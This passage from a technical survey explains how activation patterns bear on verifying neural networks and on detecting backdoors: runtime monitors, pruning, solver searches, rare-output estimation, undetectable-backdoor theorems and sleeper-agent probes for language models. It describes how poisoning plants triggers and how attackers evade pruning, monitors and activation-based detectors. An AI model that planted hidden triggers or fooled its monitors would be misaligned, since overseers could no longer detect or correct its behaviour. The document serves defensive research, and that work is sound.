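Discrete units do not guarantee easy proofs either. The competition's traffic sign networks use activations that can only be −1 or 1, yet tools proved none of the 45 properties. They found counterexamples to 36 and left nine undecided. Because most of the properties are false, these results are weak evidence of how hard true ones would be to prove.

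Some language models use ReLUs in their feed-forward layers, and developers have retrained others to use them, because the model can skip computation for neurons that output zero. Each ReLU in these models is either on or off, so a list of these states records exactly which ones were on for a given input. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 uses the square of the ReLU, which has the same two states but is quadratic when on. In both cases the attention layers are still smooth and nonlinear, so the list does not determine an affine function.

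A language model also makes a discrete choice each time it picks the next token, and it does this in a loop until the text ends. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, a method for exploring a system's possible states, to the model's outputs at the token level.

### Regions as an approximation

Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed in 2022 that researchers try to understand a neural network by studying its polytopes, the regions with a fixed activation pattern. They suggested this approach, the polytope lens, because a single neuron or direction often represents several unrelated things. In experiments on image classifiers and language models, they found that polytopes could be used to identify regions with a single meaning, and that the density of polytope boundaries reflected differences in meaning. The regions can only be approximate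 for a network with GELU or SiLU.

The idea arguably extends to smooth networks. SiLU is within 0.015 of ReLU when |z| > 6, and GELU is within 0.005 of it when |z| > 3. If most neurons are that far from zero on some input, their signs describe the network's behaviour well, at least in the feed-forward layers. The approximation also gives researchers a finite description to compare between inputs, which the exact formula does not.

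The objection is that the neurons near zero may matter most, and the sign of z is a poor guide to their slope. The sign determines the slope of a ReLU, but the slope of SiLU on the negative side ranges from 0.5 just below zero to about −0.1 at −2.4. A network can therefore respond very differently to the same small change in two inputs with identical sign patterns. Errors from thousands of neurons can also add up through the layers, and the pattern alone isn't enough to tell whether they have.

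Attention adds a separate error. Researchers often study a transformer by freezing the attention weights at their values on one input. In the two-token example, the weight on token x is 0.731 when x is 2, so the frozen formula for token 1 is 0.731x + 0.269. This gives the right output at 2, but at 3 it gives 2.462 instead of 2.762. Even at 2, its slope is 0.731 instead of 0.928, because the formula ignores how changing x changes the weights.

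Approximate regions are useful for suggesting what a network does, but a proof also needs a bound on the error. For text, one can sometimes avoid regions because the inputs are discrete. There are usually far too many possible texts to check them all (about $10^{90}$ texts of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000), but a narrow task may have few enough. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) extracts the part of a transformer that carries out such a task and uses a solver to check claims about it over a finite set of inputs. One such claim is that the extracted part and the full model give the same answers when only a chosen set of next tokens is considered. The result can be exact despite the smooth functions, but it covers only the inputs in the set.

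## Hidden triggered behaviour on rarely taken patterns

A trigger is an input feature, rare in normal use, that switches on behaviour otherwise absent. Malware authors have long put triggers in programs, and a neural network that responds to one has a backdoor. For example, a network that reads traffic signs might classify any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Some backdoors closely resemble the hidden branches that symbolic execution finds in programs. If the match were exact, the stickered sign would produce an activation pattern that ordinary signs never produce, and a solver could find it. But an attacker can avoid creating such a pattern, and in a large network a new pattern is very weak evidence of a backdoor.

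### Triggers in programs

Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues used concolic execution to find hidden behaviour in malware without its source code (*Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, 2007). Their worked example resembles MyDoom, a worm that attacks websites on set dates. The program reads the clock and attacks only if the month is 11, the day 9, the hour 10 and the minute 6. An analyst who runs it at a random minute of the year has a 1 in 525,600 chance of seeing the attack. Their tool, MineSweeper, makes the clock reading symbolic, collects the four conditions and uses a solver to find the date and time that satisfy them. It then runs the program with the clock set to those values to show what happens.

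| Malware | Trigger | Branches that depend on the trigger | Time to analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom | Date | 11 | 28 minutes |
| NetSky | Date and hour | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger | Window title | 2 | 2 minutes |
| TFN | Network command | 14 | 21 minutes |

These programs suit the method because few branches depend on the trigger and about 99.995 per cent or more of the instructions never operate on symbolic values. The analyst has to choose which kind of input to make symbolic, though MineSweeper suggests candidates.

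Malware can hide its trigger from the solver with a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number of fixed length. A good hash function leaves no practical way to work back from the number to an input. Sharif (2008), in *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation*, showed how malware can compare hashes instead of the values themselves. The path condition then requires the hash of `x` to equal a certain number, and the solver cannot find `x`. Brumley and colleagues suggest that the tool could carry on as if the condition were true. The analyst would then see the attack but not what triggers it. If the malware also encrypts the hidden code, the analyst would not see the attack either.

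### A neuron that almost never turns on

A single ReLU can be as hard to turn on by chance as the attack in the malware example. Take

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_{10} - 9.5),$$

where each input lies between 0 and 1. The neuron is on only if the ten gaps $1 - x_i$ add up to less than 0.5. These inputs fill one corner of the ten-dimensional cube, and their share of its volume is

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{10!} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-10}.$$

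Random testing needs 3.7 billion samples on average to turn the neuron on, which takes about an hour at a million samples per second. With 20 inputs and a threshold of 19.5, the share of samples that turn it on falls to about $4 \times 10^{-25}$, and testing at the same speed would take about 80 billion years.

A single linear program solves either version immediately. The maximum pre-activation is 0.5, reached when every input is 1. Neuron coverage aims to activate each neuron, so a tool such as DeepConcolic would also search for this input.

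For a neuron in a later layer, a single linear program covers only one combination of earlier phases, and a network can use those phases to compute a hash function. In the four-ReLU example, when both inputs are 0 or 1, $y = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ computes "exclusive or", $h_3$ computes "and", and $1 - x$ computes "not". The hash function SHA-256 is a long sequence of such operations, so a ReLU network can compute it and turn on a neuron for only one hash value. An LP solver could still check each path condition quickly, since each is a list of linear inequalities, but it could not find the right pattern among all the others.

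### Dormant neurons in backdoored networks

Ordinary backdoors are much cruder than a hash. The attacker typically adds the trigger to some training images and gives them the wrong label, so the network learns to associate the trigger with that label. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that the resulting backdoor can resemble the rare neuron above. In backdoored face and speech recognition networks, triggered inputs activated neurons that were dormant on clean inputs, confirming an earlier finding by Gu and colleagues.

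One defence is to prune the neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons by average activation and removes the least active first. In the experiments, the attack stopped working once the defender had removed between 68 and 82 per cent of the neurons, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to its original level. However, the first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Dormancy is therefore a poor clue to which neurons carry the attack, since most dormant neurons do nothing.

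*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) divides the training examples for each label into two groups, based on how similar their activation values are in the last hidden layer. The network labels a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit" for a different reason than it does a real speed limit sign, so the poisoned examples tend to end up in a separate group. The defender needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished network does not have.

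Both defences depend on differences in how the network processes triggered and clean inputs, which an attacker who controls training can reduce. The attacker can train the network to give both kinds of input similar activations, or to use the same neurons for both. In tests of one later attack, *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), pruning dormant neurons lowered accuracy on clean inputs more than it weakened the attack, however many neurons the defender removed.

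A backdoor doesn't even need to change a phase. Suppose that $x$ is a normal image feature between 0.1 and 1, and $t$ is a corner pixel that is 0 in every ordinary image. The neuron

$$h = \max(0,\; x + 10t)$$

is on for every image. If the network changes its answer when $h$ exceeds 2, no ordinary image can cause the change, while an image with $t = 0.5$ always does. The activation pattern is the same in both cases, as with the adversarial examples that DeepCheck found inside a single pattern. Only the size of the activation gives the trigger away.

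### Monitors that store the patterns seen in training

A network's owner can also wait for the trigger to appear in use. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka propose a monitor that compares each new input's pattern with those from training. It works in three steps:

1. After training, the monitor runs the training data through the network. For each class, it records the on/off pattern of one layer for every correctly classified example.
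2. It enlarges each set by adding all patterns that differ from a recorded one in at most γ neurons, where the user chooses γ.
3. In use, it looks up the new input's pattern in the set for the predicted class, and raises a warning if the pattern is missing.

In a layer of 200 neurons, each recorded pattern has 20,100 neighbours that differ from it in one or two places, so the enlarged sets are big. The monitor therefore stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that tests one neuron after another. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For wider layers, the monitor checks only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class, so it misses a trigger that acts through the others.

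A warning means the network's decision has no similar precedent in its training data. Such decisions are more likely to be wrong, and *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes the monitor as effective at reporting misclassifications. The paper also records the patterns of wrong decisions, so that new inputs can be compared with known mistakes. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) surveys further variants. One doesn't use decision diagrams and was among the best methods at the time for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Another stores the range of each neuron's values instead of its phase. A range monitor would detect the corner pixel in the example above, because $h$ never exceeds 1 on ordinary images.

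### Why a new pattern is weak evidence

Most new patterns have nothing to do with a trigger. Suppose a network has 1,000 ReLUs, and each is in its usual phase on 99 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Two random inputs then have the same pattern with probability

$$(0.99^2 + 0.01^2)^{1000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Even with 60,000 training images, at most about one new image in 8,000 would match a training pattern, so a monitor of the whole network would warn about nearly every image. Real neurons depend on one another, which makes matches more common, but the experiments described earlier also found many different patterns. In the ACAS Xu network of Gopinath and colleagues, 5,532 inputs had 3,600 different patterns in the first five layers.

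Allowing small differences does not solve the problem. In the calculation above, two ordinary inputs differ in about 20 neurons on average. A monitor that accepts differences of that size will also accept an ordinary input on which one extra neuron has switched on, and one neuron may be enough for a backdoor.

Ignoring the less predictable neurons helps, at a price. The partial patterns of Geng and colleagues illustrate this for the 980 test images of the digit 0:

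| Neurons in the pattern have the same phase in at least | Test images of 0 that match |
|---|---|
| 100% of training images | 967 |
| 99% | 775 |
| 95% | 376 |
| 90% | 111 |

A monitor based on the last of these patterns would reject 89 per cent of ordinary zeros. One based on the pattern in the top row would reject only 13 of them, but it would accept 20 images of other digits.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be too high when triggers are rare. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean inputs and one input in a million contains the trigger, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. The monitor is useful if a false alarm does little harm, for instance because the system can briefly hand control to a person, but it is much less useful for proving that a network has a backdoor.

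### Finding tampering with a solver

Rarity can still help a solver decide where to look first. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that trains a network and sends it to a cloud provider it does not fully trust. The provider could add a backdoor by changing some weights. The company cannot see the weights of the provider's copy, but it can send inputs and compare the answers with those of its own copy. It therefore wants an input whose answer would change noticeably after such tampering.

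Docena and colleagues model one typical attack, because an exact search would have to cover every possible tampered network. The attack increases a few weights in the last layer and lowers others or leaves them unchanged. They use the SMT solver Z3 to search for an image, close to a real one, on which the attack would shift the network's output. They count a shift of more than one percentage point as tampering. Storing the same weights at a different numerical precision changed the output by at most 0.004 percentage points, 1/250 of this threshold.

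To speed up the search, the algorithm profiles the network's decisions. It runs the training data through the network and counts how often each ReLU is on and off. In a toy network with ten ReLUs, one neuron was on for 828 of 1,000 inputs, another for all of them, and a third for none. The algorithm first fixes every neuron in its usual phase, which removes all the branches from the solver's problem. If the solver finds nothing within 20 seconds, the algorithm frees the least predictable neuron and tries again.

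| ReLUs in the three hidden layers | Z3 alone | Z3 with profiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 71 s | 111 s |
| 40, 20, 20 | failed | 65 s |
| 50, 30, 10 | solved | 264 s |
| 50, 30, 20 | failed | 230 s |
| 60, 40, 20 | failed | 36 s |
| 90, 60, 30 | failed | failed |

The networks only distinguished stop signs from speed limit signs in images of 14 by 14 pixels, so the method is far from practical for large networks. Docena and colleagues say that their search is complete, but the algorithm as printed stops before checking the case in which every neuron is free, so a result of "no solution" does not prove that none exists. The method also requires a trusted original network, so it cannot help if the training data was already poisoned.

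Profiling could also guide a search for triggers if the rarest patterns were checked first. A neuron that was off for all 1,000 inputs may be off for every possible input, or a rare input may turn it on. The data alone can only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that random inputs of the same kind turn it on less than 0.3 per cent of the time. For a small network, a solver can determine whether any input turns the neuron on, but someone would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour is harmful.

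### Proving that no trigger of a given form exists

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Pham and Sun fix a success rate and the form of the trigger, such as a small patch at a given place in the image. They then try to show that no trigger of this form changes the label to the attacker's target at that rate. This method doesn't require deciding which neurons look suspicious.

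A backdoor trigger has to work on many images, which makes it easier to test for. A patch that works on 90 per cent of images works on all of five randomly chosen images with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. For each group of five, a verifier can treat the patch's pixels as unknowns shared by all five images and try to prove that no pixel values change all five labels. If a patch that worked on 90 per cent of images existed, the verifier would find this proof for ten random groups in a row with a probability of only about 0.0001.

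The conclusion is statistical, although the proof for each group is exact, and it covers only the chosen form of trigger. A proof about 3×3-pixel patches does not rule out other triggers, such as a larger patch, a faint pattern over the whole image or a pair of sunglasses.

### Weighing patterns by their probability

Some tools estimate how likely bad behaviour is instead of checking whether it can occur. *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) presents SpaceScanner, which runs the network on concrete inputs and collects the path condition of each new pattern. For each pattern, it then bounds the probability that an input falls in the part of the pattern's polyhedron where the property fails.

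For the four-ReLU network with inputs spread evenly over the unit square, suppose we want the probability that the output exceeds 0.4. The pattern 1101 covers 3/8 of the square, and the output exceeds 0.4 on 0.095 of the square within it. The true probability is therefore at least 0.095. It is at most 0.72, because the output might exceed 0.4 everywhere in the unexplored 5/8. The bounds tighten with each pattern:

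| Patterns explored | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 0.095 | 0.72 |
| 1101, 1111 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 1101, 1111, 1100 | 0.19 | 0.315 |
| All four | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The probability of any undiscovered behaviour is at most the unexplored share. For the rare neuron with ten inputs, exploring only the "off" pattern leaves an unexplored share of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$. In a large network, where almost every input has its own pattern, the unexplored share would stay close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

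As in ordinary verification, bounding many patterns together works better than checking them one at a time. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) solved SpaceScanner's ACAS Xu problems in 18 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on pre-activations and proves that its method is sound and complete for feedforward ReLU networks. The problem is still at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so no tool is likely to be fast on every network.

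### Estimating rare outputs without a proof

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave up guaranteed bounds to study transformers. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens whose true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, so with random sampling most of these tokens would never be the top prediction.

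Importance sampling changes the input distribution so that the rare event happens often, then weights each sample to correct for the change. For the rare neuron above, one could draw each gap $1 - x_i$ from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. About 54 per cent of the samples would then turn the neuron on. It is difficult to know which way to shift the distribution, so Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to choose the direction.

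Their alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), estimates the token's probability without having to find an input that produces it. QLD records the activations just before the output, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token, and it is accurate only if the two parts are close to independent.

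Importance sampling did better overall, but Wu and Hilton point out that it must fail on a model that computes SHA-256, because nobody can find an input with a given hash. We can still easily estimate the probability of that hash, about $2^{-256}$, by treating the output as random.

The hash example also shows why a low probability offers little protection against an attacker. The estimate is the same whether or not somebody knows an input that produces the hash, and anyone who knows one can use it at will. To address this, Wu and Hilton propose choosing an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use, and looking for catastrophic behaviour anywhere in it. The probabilities would then be far smaller than those in their tests. With the models' vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a particular sequence of ten tokens has a probability of about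 $10^{-47}$ if all tokens are equally likely.

Two successors appeared in 2026. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tends to overestimate their probabilities. Their method searches among activations in stages. Applied to the rare neuron, it would start with random points, keep the half with the highest pre-activation, replace the rest with altered copies of those kept, and repeat. Each round halves the probability of the region still being searched, so the method would reach the "on" region after about 32 rounds.

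Their method was generally more accurate than QLD when the score weighted overestimates and underestimates equally. QLD scored better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty, as one might want in a safety audit. Searching among activations resembles MineSweeper's method of continuing past a condition it cannot solve. It has a similar weakness, because the activations it finds may not correspond to any real text.

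*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with a method that passes an approximate description of the whole distribution of activations through the network layer by layer. On random ReLU networks, the error stayed under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with a similar amount of computation. The method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that trained or adversarially chosen networks will require information about how the weights were produced, which an attacker is unlikely to provide.

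### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors evade every efficient test. One theorem covers testers who can run the network but cannot see its weights. If secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers generally believe, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester of this kind can find even one input on which the original and altered networks differ.

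Another theorem applies even if the tester can read all the weights and the training data. It covers networks with a random hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to lattices, is hard to solve. A similar result for a random layer of ReLUs assumes that a faint, sparse direction in random data is hard to detect.

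For these networks, no efficient method based on dormant neurons, clusters or activation patterns can reliably tell a backdoored network from an honest one. The theorems don't rule out a complete verifier, but only because it may take exponential time. The results apply much less to backdoors that attackers create by poisoning data, which are not guaranteed to be undetectable, and the theorem about visible weights does not cover deep networks in which every layer is trained.

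### Triggers in language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Most language models have no on/off phases to record, so detectors use the activation values.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers studied models that they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A linear classifier on the models' activations predicted this misbehaviour almost perfectly, although its training examples did not include the trigger. The researchers cautioned that this result might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoors. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker who prepares for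 such detectors can often stop them from flagging harmful behaviour, though on a harder task, writing database queries, evading the detectors made the model perform worse.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches a model for a trigger before anyone uses it. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner can extract fragments of these. It then tests which fragments cause the unusual attention patterns and outputs that accompany a trigger. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but it depends on the model having memorised something it can leak, so it would not find a trigger that the model stored only as a hash.
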